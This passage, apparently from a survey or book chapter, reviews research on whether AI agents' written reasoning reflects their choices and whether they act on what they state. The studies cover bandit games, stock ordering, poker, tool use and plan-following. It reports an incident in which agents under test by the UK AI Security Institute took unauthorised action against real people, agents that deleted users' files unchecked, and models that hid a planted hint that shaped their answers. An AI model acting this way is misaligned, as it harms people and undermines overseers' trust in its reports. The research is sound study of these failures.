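Adding a single sentence could change which move the model preferred. The experimenters added a line, written as if the model had looked at the grid again, saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the preference switched to the suggested move every time. When it was at least 0.95, the preference still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases, so the sentence's content mattered, not just the added tokens. However, the model had to answer immediately afterwards. If it had been able to continue reasoning, it might have looked at the grid again and rejected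 the suggestion.

Editing the activations had much less effect than swapping the text. From the activations at the last dozen reasoning tokens, a classifier could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to these activations produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all of these activations with those from another decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases at the best of the tested layers. The activations may still influence the choice. The classifier predicted how *decided* the model was, which may be stored in a different place from the move it favours. The edits also changed only twelve positions at one layer, so the network could still use the rest of the original reasoning in the prompt, whereas swapping the text changes far more of the input at once.

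Brauer and colleagues got a clearer positive result with a related technique, moving the stored activations at the dots from one arithmetic problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from around rank 96 to around rank 11 among the model's candidates, and it became the model's output in 13% of cases. Hidden computation can therefore affect an answer even when the visible text contains no reasoning.

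Researchers developed tests of this kind before applying them to agents. The tests measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer or action. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The search for the commitment point repeats the first test at many points along a trace, and the test with borrowed reasoning resembles the second.

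The tests support different conclusions. If cutting the text leaves the answer unchanged, the model didn't need the missing part for that answer, but it may have needed the part before the cut. If the answer changes, the model may have needed the content or only the extra tokens, and a control with filler can help separate the two. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, that is good evidence that the content matters. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or noticed the error and corrected it. Borrowed reasoning shows that text can override the situation in the prompt, but such a mismatch would rarely arise in normal use, so the effect may be a different size in an ordinary run. A successful activation edit shows that something at the edited place influences the action, while a failed one may just have been the wrong edit.

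None of them shows that the text is complete, either. Brauer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models relied on a hint planted in the prompt and often failed to mention it in their reasoning. Such a trace could omit the hint that decided the answer even if every sentence in it affected the answer and swapping the trace changed it.

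## Stating the right action and taking another

An agent can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing. For example, it may diagnose the bug in auth.ts and then edit the wrong line. The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between how often an agent states or represents the right choice and how often it makes that choice. Okcu and colleagues estimated a closely related belief-action gap from activations.

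To measure the gap between knowledge and action, a researcher has to score both on the same decisions. Action is usually easy to score, but knowledge is harder. Studies have counted very different things as knowledge: writing out a correct formula, naming a problem in a weekly report, answering a question in a separate conversation, or having activations from which a classifier can predict the right answer.

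### A formula for choosing buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a game called a *multi-armed bandit*. The agent gets 50 presses on a set of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know. Pressing the best button found so far gives a decent reward, but an untried one may be better, and the agent can only find out by pressing it.

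The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, is a standard way to balance the two. It gives every button $a$ a score

$$U_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the agent has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The agent then presses the button with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has an average of 0.6 from 16 presses and blue has 0.3 from four. Red scores 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.22 = 1.52, so the agent presses blue despite its lower average. A button with no presses has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries every button once before it repeats any.

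Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, play 64 copies of the game, with instructions to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted a rationale as correct if the button with the highest score in the text also had the highest true score, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. By this measure, 87% of the rationales were correct, but the model made the optimal choice only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time.

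The paper isn't entirely clear about what these percentages are shares of. It describes 58% as the share of correct rationales that came with a greedy choice, but its introduction gives 64% for the same quantity. The 87% is the sum of a row in the results, so the entries in that row must be shares of all decisions. If 58% and 21% are two of those entries, then about 67% of the decisions with a correct rationale were greedy and 24% were optimal. On either reading of the 58%, greedy choices were nearly three times as common as optimal ones.

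The definitions also make the result narrower than it sounds. Once the agent has tried every button, the greedy choice and the optimal choice are the same, and Schmied and colleagues count it as optimal. Every choice in the greedy column was therefore made while at least one button was untried. To have a correct rationale then, the model only had to give an untried button an infinite score.

In one response, printed in full, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It computed a score of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote infinity for the other buttons, with a note that it would explore them later. (The averages it had written down should have given scores of about 1.59 and 1.75, but this makes no difference to the choice.) It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The model took the action it had stated, but it was wrong to call 1.47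 the highest score in a list that included infinity.

Gemma could use information about the buttons once it had some. When the experimenters made it try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB. When it explored on its own in a ten-button game, with ordinary instructions to reason step by step, it tried only about 65% of the buttons in 50 presses. Without written reasoning, it tried about 25%.

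Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. Each model wrote a rationale and pressed a button, and training made the rationales and choices that earned higher rewards more likely. After training, both models lost less reward relative to the best button. The 2B model had tried about 40% of ten buttons before training, and this share rose by about 12 percentage points. It also became less likely to press the button that appeared most often in its history. When the history contained few repetitions, such choices fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward during training for pressing an untried button further raised the share of buttons tried, from 50% to 70%.

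Written reasoning mattered for this kind of training. The 2B model trained without it barely matched the untrained model that used it. But when trained to imitate UCB's choices directly, the model did about as well as UCB whether or not the examples included the calculations, so in this game, at least, a model can learn to act well without first writing out its reasons.

The paper credits reinforcement learning with narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but after training it measured only exploration and lost reward. It did not repeat the UCB test on the trained models, and the 27B model that took the test was not among them. The training clearly improved the models' choices, but the paper did not check whether those choices followed more closely from the scores the models had computed.

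### Twenty-six weeks of stock orders

In the bandit game, the formula picks out one action, but most problems an agent diagnoses leave open how much to do about them. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts the agent in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six things can go wrong out of its sight: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, the quality of deliveries and the canal on the shipping route. Every week the agent reads noisy figures, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth. It must then place an order, which can be for zero units, with a written rationale.

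Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 and takes one. Every unit of unmet demand costs $20, and every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

A high bill at the end could mean that the agent misread the situation or that it read it correctly and responded badly. To separate the two, Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy that receives only the agent's weekly figures. If the policy could also see the hidden states, part of the difference between it and the agent would come from the extra information. The policy uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hidden state, samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions against each and takes the cheapest. This is feasible because the six hidden processes don't affect one another and aren't affected by the agent's actions. Their independence also means that every policy can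 face exactly the same sequence of events.

The comparison at the low end is a rule that ignores every warning sign. It tops up the stock, counting orders on the way, to a fixed level of about 93 units: 80 for four weeks of average demand and 13 for safety. If $C$ is the total cost, an agent's skill is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

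so zero means no better than the simple rule and one means as good as the reference. In one sequence of events the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26.

Four models each went through fifty such sequences once.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay in weeks | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that still ran out of stock |
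|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems, and the two with the worst skill scores noticed them slightly sooner. Those two models would have spent less on average if they had ignored the figures and followed the simple rule.

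An agent can fail by responding too little or too much, because both cost money. An agent that reacts weakly to a blocked port pays $20 for every sale it misses. An agent that flies in 20 units pays $300, which is worth it only if it would otherwise have missed at least 15 sales (ignoring any later use of leftover units). The statement that the port is congested is true in both cases.

Claude Sonnet 5 did too little in the sequence used for the calculation above. It diagnosed the congestion in week 16 and immediately stopped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks and demand was rising. It still ordered nothing, writing that it had 104 units in transit and that ordering more would add to "an already oversized pipeline", but those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. The run ended with four weeks of empty shelves, each costing $660 to $823. The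 reference policy had kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted when the canal closed for two weeks. It diagnosed the closure correctly, but within two weeks of doing so it had locked in freight rates for four weeks, flown in units and ordered 80 more by sea, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on the way. The closure soon ended, but the company went on paying for the response, and the run's skill score was −1.45.

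A model can err in different directions in different sequences. In the nine sequences where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule, its spending on air freight alone exceeded the whole difference, and about nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended to hold back. It mentioned spikes in freight prices in its rationales, but in 87% of the sequences with a spike it never locked in a rate. It still had the best overall score.

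Deb and Krishnan warn against ranking models by the last column of the table, although it looks like a direct measure of the knowing-doing gap. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the problem weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed, and the other models show the same pattern. Severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to cause stockouts. A low rate may also just mean that the agent bought too much protection, as seems to have happened with the two weakest models.

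Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control rather than at working out the hidden state. That conclusion calls for more caution, because the scoring credits a model for naming a problem while it exists but doesn't penalize it for naming one that doesn't exist. An agent that listed all six problems every week would detect 100% of them without delay. If Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raise alarms more readily than the others, that could explain both how quickly they detect problems and how much they spend, and the published rates can't rule this out.

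The reference policy also has the exact probability that congestion will last another week, whereas the models get only a general verbal description. When Claude Sonnet 5 counted on its 104 units, it may have misjudged when they would arrive. That would be a failure of prediction, even though it correctly diagnosed the congestion. The experiment does show that quickly naming the right problem nearly nine times out of ten isn't enough to beat a rule that doesn't take problems into account.

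### Poker, with the decision on its own line

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent's actions can depart from its reasoning. The agent can draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or it can draw a conclusion and then not act on it. The agents played simulated Texas Hold'em poker, with four copies of the same model at a table.

Wang measured how often a model's action differed from its stated conclusion in two ways. The first used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise", and it found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The second compared the action with the decision each model had written on a separate, labelled line. These differed in only 0.7% of cases for Claude, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

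Nearly all of the apparent gap came from the program. A player thinking about a hand will write something like "I could call here, but raising is stronger", which mentions two moves. The program took the last phrase that matched its list, and this was often the wrong one. Other studies that extract an agent's knowledge from prose run a similar risk. Deb and Krishnan had a language model label the problems named in each rationale, and a different model gave exactly the same labels in only 43 of 100 sampled weeks. Agreement was 89% on problems that really existed, which are the ones that affect the scores.

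To test the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had the agent write four lines before acting: its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. *Equity* is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average. *Pot odds* are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot will hold once the player has paid. If a player has to pay 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 / 60 = 0.167. The rule, supplied in the prompt, was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in.

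In one of Wang's examples, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Putting 10 chips into a pot of 50 would return an average of 0.42 × 60 = 25.2 chips, so staying in is clearly right. The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, well below the agent's equity. The agent copied out the rule correctly, then wrote that it had decided to call because of "the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". As in Gemma's error with the green button, the agent had the inputs and the rule but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

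Of Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes in which all four lines were readable, 38% came from an equity estimate that was off by more than 0.15 and 33% from misapplying the rule. The remaining 29% were close to a threshold. DeepSeek-Reasoner's main problem was bad estimates, which caused about half of its mistakes, while only 8% came from misapplying the rule.

When Haiku misapplied the rule, it erred on the side of caution 99.5% of the time. Wang argues that trouble with arithmetic would produce errors in both directions, so the model must be hedging. But some of this one-sidedness could come from the rule itself, because raising is its boldest move and any departure from raising has to be more cautious. The size of the errors is better evidence. Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, which is hard to explain as a slip in comparing two numbers. When Wang added an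 instruction to apply the rule mechanically and without caveats, the share of decisions that misapplied it fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

Calling with 0.42 may not have been a mistake. Wang used a simplified rule because nobody can compute the exact best play for several players at this scale, and a good player might have reasons to call. The agent had written down a rule that pointed to one move and a judgement that pointed to another, and it followed the judgement. If "knowing" the right action means having copied a rule from the prompt two lines earlier, acting against that knowledge isn't always a fault.

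Claude Sonnet 5's trouble at the port fits the same pattern, since the model wrote that more orders were unnecessary and then placed none. Agents seem to rarely state one action and immediately take another, but they depart much more often from a written plan of many steps.

### Calculators, deleted files and a test incident

A model can also be said to know something when its activations contain the relevant information, even if it writes nothing. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested this with four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They gave each model 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, ten times each, without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model on any item it got wrong at least once. Then they offered the model a calculator or a search engine.

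The models either skipped a tool they needed or used one they didn't need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the questions. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the highest rate of these mismatches, used the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed it and 31% of those where it didn't. Skipping a needed tool is much more serious than making an unnecessary call, which is wasteful but harmless. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic were unnecessary calls to the calculator for sums it could have done unaided.

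Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the model's activations whether a tool was necessary, and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, but necessity was harder to predict for factual questions. In most cases of mismatch, the necessity probe was right and the model's action was wrong. The researchers then used the necessity probe to control the model, forcing a tool call when it predicted one was necessary and blocking calls otherwise. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, this cut the mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4%.

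*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three tests built from the same 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. In one case, the user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Nine models released between 2023 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took all three tests.

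| Test | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Judge a short description of the risky action | Over 98% |
| Judge the full record of what the agent did | 60% to 88% |
| Continue from just before the risky action and act safely | 5% to 26% |

The drop is large, but the tests aren't equally hard. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would have scored 100% on both tests of judgement. To pass the test of action, the model needed the highest possible safety rating from another language model, in situations chosen because agents had already gone wrong in them. The gap between judging and acting is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on how the tests were designed.

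In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had behaved this way. Actions like these don't by themselves show whether a model knew they were harmful.

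### Absent, unused or unconnected

When an agent that seems to know better does the wrong thing, there are at least three possible explanations. It may lack the knowledge after all. It may have the knowledge but not recall it while acting. Or the knowledge may be present when the agent chooses but have no effect on the choice.

To check whether an agent lacks knowledge, researchers need to ask it about the same decision, in as much detail as the action requires. Wang's four lines are useful because they provide this detail. They show that about half of DeepSeek-Reasoner's mistakes began with a wrong estimate, which a better link between reasoning and action would not have fixed. Deb and Krishnan ask for less detail than the task needs, because an agent can name the congested port without knowing how long the congestion will last. Tang and colleagues' short descriptions have the same weakness.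 It is easier to recognise that deleting unchecked files is risky when someone has described it in those words than to notice the risk in the middle of a job.

If an agent has the relevant knowledge but doesn't recall it when acting, a reminder that adds no new facts should change what it does. Tang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They had a second copy of the same model summarise the situation, judge the agent's proposed action and send it back with criticism if it looked risky. With this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 79.6% of cases, up from 18.3%. The only extra information the second copy had was its instructions on what to look for.

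A prompt with safety guidelines raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure to 55.2%. This is weaker evidence, since guidelines can also tell a model what counts as unsafe. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, reasoned before acting with or without the guidelines, but acted safely in only 15.6% of cases without them and 69.2% with them. It seems to have reasoned about how to finish the task, and to have considered the risks only when something in the prompt brought them up.

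Gemma and Haiku didn't lack a reminder, because the scores and the rule were already in the text just before the choice. These two cases are the best candidates for knowledge with no connection to the action. But Wang's instruction to apply the rule mechanically halved Haiku's misapplications without telling it anything new about the cards. The rule must therefore have had some influence on Haiku's choice, but the model's caution had outweighed it. There is no comparable test for Gemma. If it were told to press any button with an infinite score and still pressed green, the case for a missing connection would be much stronger.

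Cheng and colleagues looked inside the network for the missing connection. Each of their probes corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The directions for "a tool is necessary" and "call a tool" were almost at right angles at the last word of the question in the last layers, where the model is about to produce its next token. They found the same in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The mismatch also persisted when the necessity probe's predictions had very high confidence, so it wasn't limited to doubtful cases.

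This is consistent with the model having the information and not using it, but doesn't prove it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles anyway. Long sums are also visibly harder than short ones, so the probe may be detecting the length of the problem rather than anything the model represents about its own abilities. Pushing the activations along the "call a tool" direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the mismatched decisions, so that direction does affect behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not push along the "necessary" direction because they argued that no output shows what the model believes, but a tool call is itself an output. If pushing towards "necessary" left the number of calls unchanged, that would be direct evidence that the two directions are disconnected.

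The agents' behaviour at AISI could fit any of the three explanations. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether such conduct is harmful could help narrow them down. If it answered yes, that judgement might still never have come up during the attack, so the next test would be to have the model write it down in the same run, just before it acts. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* proposes something similar for social situations, where models correctly infer what other people think but then choose actions that don't fit. The model has to spell out those thoughts before it decides.

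Making a model state its view first can backfire when the statement is wrong. Cheng and colleagues also tried asking their models whether they needed a tool before letting them answer. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, this changed whether Qwen3-8B used the calculator, but the models' yes-or-no answers matched their real needs only weakly. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for all 817 factual questions and then never searched. Its actions always matched its answers, but it had failed at least once on 28% of those questions without a search engine.

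## Writing a full plan first and then following it

The longer a plan is, the more chances an agent has to depart from it. One way to keep the agent to the plan is to have one model call write it and later calls carry it out. Shakey also had a separate planner and executor, but a language model used as the executor can write any command, including one that isn't in the plan.

### What passes from planner to executor

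In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a planner and an executor for websites from two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The planner receives the user's request and the code of the open page. In one example, a user on OpenStreetMap asks for the driving time from a hotel to an arena. The planner writes five steps, each with a few sentences of reasoning: open the directions form, enter the hotel, enter the arena, start the search and read the driving time from the results. The executor receives this plan and the page, and writes one command at a time. It turns the first step into a click on element 15, the directions icon.

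A fixed plan can't allow for what the planner hasn't seen. In another example, the user wants to know how long it takes to walk from a museum to a library at the university CMU. The plan starts by searching for libraries at CMU, but the search finds nothing. Erdogan and colleagues therefore added a version in which the planner writes a new plan after every action, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions. The new plan has the executor search for a "Library near CMU" instead. The rewritten plan also serves as a memory, because the planner can copy a name or number it has just seen into the remaining steps.

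They tested the system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. These are the success rates in percent.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained, one fixed plan | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

Adding written reasoning to both parts raised the best result to 57.6%. The untrained planner slightly improved the untrained executor's results but reduced the trained executor's successes by more than a third. Erdogan and colleagues think this planner had too little information about the websites and that its plans led the executor to make mistakes. To train a better planner, they used a language model to infer plans that would have produced the successful runs, and then to generate thousands of similar plans.

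The trained executor scored about seven points higher with one fixed plan than with none. Replanning added another ten points, but a planner that sees every new page is closer to choosing the next step itself, while the executor finds the right button, than to writing a full plan for the executor to follow.

### Plan modes in coding agents

Several coding agents let the user approve a plan before the agent changes anything. *Plan mode*, a page from Anthropic's training material, shows a sample plan for a web page where customers can check their claims. The plan lists the files to change, the order of work, a risk (another system accepts only 50 requests a second) and the tests that will show the work is done. Claude can't edit files until the engineer accepts the plan, and the system logs the plan, its revisions and who accepted it.

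Continue's *What is Plan mode?* explains how another coding assistant does this. The program removes the built-in tools that edit files or run commands and leaves those that only read. It also leaves any outside tools the user has connected, some of which may well be able to change things. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar mode, in which the agent is limited to reading and then gives the user a plan to review.

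All three products enforce a period of planning, but not the plan itself. Once the agent has its editing tools back, it can use them for steps that aren't in the plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code can also ask the user for permission before most edits, shell commands and network access. But these requests depend on the type of action, not on whether the plan includes it, so the user has to notice any departure from the plan.

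### How often the declared order survives

Oota and colleagues compared an agent that has the plan in its prompt with one whose program hands out the steps. They used three open-weight models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. The tasks came from the household game ALFWorld, two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each model worked under three conditions:

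- In the first, the agent ran a plain ReAct loop with no declared plan.
- In the second, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, which went into the prompt of the same loop.
- In the third, the model chose a type of plan, and a fixed rule sent the task to a program built for that type.

There were four types of plan. A *predefined* plan is complete before the first action and never changes. With a *sequential* plan, the agent carries out one step and may then revise the rest. A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into subgoals and splits those into smaller ones, which the program passes to separate model calls. In *search*, the model writes as many as four plans and tries each from a fresh start. A judge that can't see the correct result then picks the best attempt.

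For the second condition, a program checked whether the agent's actions matched all the plan's steps in the declared order. Extra actions didn't count against the agent. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to the wrong countertop first, but then did everything in order.

The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the declared order. Each range covers the three models.

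| | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but this leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper attributes the better results on WebArena to short plans of three or four steps, but its table shows an average of 5.1 to 6.7 steps there, about as many as on the other benchmarks, so something else must explain the results.

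Longer plans fail the check more often partly because a single missing step fails the whole plan. If every step had an 80% chance of passing, about 37% of plans with 4–5 steps would pass, and about 23% of plans with 6–7 steps. DeepSeek-V4's figures on ALFWorld are 37% and 21%. Gemma's drop from 50% to 5% is much too steep to explain this way, but its longer plans were also of a different type. Its sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and passed 49% of the time, while its hierarchical plans averaged 10 steps and passed less than 1% of the time.

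The checker is only roughly accurate. Two people independently judged whether 100 of the ALFWorld runs followed their plans, and they agreed on 71. They would have agreed on about 55 by chance, so their *kappa* was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker's kappa with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, so it is about as good as a second person, but people often disagree. A longer plan also gives the checker more chances to miss a match, so part of the fall with length may be measurement error.

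### What enforcing the plan adds

Putting a plan in the prompt changed success rates very little. They rose in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. The gains came when a program controlled the plan, as these success rates (in percent) for DeepSeek-V4 show.

| | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
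|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 3.8 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Predefined, enforced | 55.6 | 4.8 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential, enforced | 63.3 | 5.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 84.0 | 4.1 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search, enforced | 91.8 | 5.7 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

The rise from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld may not come only from following a plan, because the two systems also differ in other ways. Predefined plans give the closest comparison, since almost the only difference is that the program gives the model the steps in order. This raised DeepSeek-V4's score by about eight points on ALFWorld, barely changed it on Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, and lowered it by ten points on WebArena. Gemma gained far more on ALFWorld, rising from 15.3% to 51.5%. It had solved only 11.2% of the tasks in the plain loop, so a model that performs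 badly in the loop may benefit a lot from receiving one small step at a time.

"Enforced" is also a strong word for what these programs do. In the ALFWorld instructions for three of the four types, the assigned step or candidate plan is "a HINT, not a rigid script" or simply a hint, to be ignored if the task needs something else. The program controls the order of the steps it hands out, but the executor is free to depart from each one. Oota and colleagues counted these runs as having kept their order by construction and didn't run the order checker on them.

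Their figures for *plan adherence*, the share of a plan's steps that the agent completes, suggest that the best results didn't depend on finishing the plan. In one set of runs on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. Hierarchical plans were still its most successful type on that benchmark. They also have the model work on the task in many more separate calls, which might help even if it departs from the plan.

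Search also makes several attempts, usually three or four per task. To test how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the plain loop three times and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, a household game, this raised DeepSeek-V4 from 44.0% to 52.6%, still far below search. Qwen3.6 reached 66.4% with three plain attempts, against 79.6% with search. On SWE-bench Verified, three plain attempts did about as well as search or slightly better. Search therefore has a real advantage in the household game, where competing plans can cover different guesses about where an object is, but not in software repair.

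On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 solved 79.6% of the tasks with search alone, while at least one of the four types of plan succeeded on 92.5%. This difference does not necessarily mean that an agent would benefit from choosing a type of plan for each task, because chance could also produce a gap. If each type had an independent 50% chance of solving any task, at least one of the four would succeed 94% of the time, even though no type suited any task better than another.

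Retries give a fairer comparison. When Qwen3.6 used search three times on each task, at least one run succeeded on 94.0% of tasks, slightly more than with the four different types. Across the models and benchmarks where this was tested, three runs of the best single type came within three percentage points of the four-type success rate, so most of the apparent benefit of choosing came from having more attempts.

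The models' choices of plan type led to no more success than shuffling the same choices at random among the tasks. Letting DeepSeek-V4 reason before choosing lowered its success on ALFWorld from 72.1% to 65.6%. Showing it examples of tasks with suitable plan types then raised its success from 65.6% to 81.2%.

### Judging a plan on paper

Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, given only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was never larger than 0.181, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek-V4's plans in the prompt and its sequential plans both averaged 2.84, but it succeeded on 48% of tasks with the plans in the prompt and 64% with the sequential plans. Its search plans had a lower average rating, 2.53, but the highest success rate.

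Plan quality may still matter despite this result. Most plans had ratings close to the maximum, and ratings that barely vary can't predict much. The judge also couldn't tell whether the mug was on the countertop, which may matter more than whether the steps are clear and in a sensible order. In the *Plan-and-Act* experiment, a better planner raised an untrained executor's success rate from 14.2% to 29.6% without any replanning. That planner had learned from plans based on successful runs on the same kind of website, so its advantage came from knowledge that a judge reading the plan might not have.

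### When someone else supplies the plan

Coding agents often receive a general plan in their instructions instead of writing one. The standard plan in SWE-agent, a widely used program for repairing software, is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch with tests. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, using the standard plan and seven variations, including no plan at all. They gave each run a compliance score

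$$PC = (C \cdot O \cdot F)^{1/3}$$

where $C$ is the share of planned phases that appear in the run and $O$ is the share whose first appearances come in the right order. $F$ is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds of activity. In one failed run, the agent found the code, patched it and submitted the patch without any tests. This gives $C$ = 0.5, $O$ = 0.5 and $F$ = 1, so $PC$ = 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, through both $C$ and $O$. Running the project's existing tests lowers $F$ because the standard plan doesn't mention them, though Liu and colleagues consider this good practice.

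All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, since they followed much of the same routine without instructions. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, although that model had followed the plan least closely. A plan can therefore affect an agent's work even when the agent skips parts of it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates for all four models, though compliance clearly rose only for DeepSeek-V3.

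Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small more consistently wrote tests to reproduce the bug when they had no plan than when they had a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The models seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, it wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 cases. Adding a harmless final summary to the plan caused the same error in 413 cases, so its failures may have more to do with the wording of the prompt than with the missing phase.

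A plan can also work well as text, without a program handing out the steps. In *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads a list of milestones and gets a hint only when it is stuck or has attempted an invalid action. With Qwen3-32B, this system solved 99.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. It also shows the agent successful runs from earlier tasks, so the result can't be credited to the milestones alone. The paper says that failures come mostly from not following the milestones well, but gives no figure for this.

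### Fault or adaptation

Checking whether an agent followed its plan's steps in order doesn't show why it left the plan. One plan in the ALFWorld runs had two alternatives, one if the tomato was in the fridge and one if it was on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge and then took a tomato from the countertop. Completing both alternatives would have been absurd, but the general rule requires every step in order. Shakey's executor also skipped a step, pushing two boxes together, when it found that the boxes were already together.

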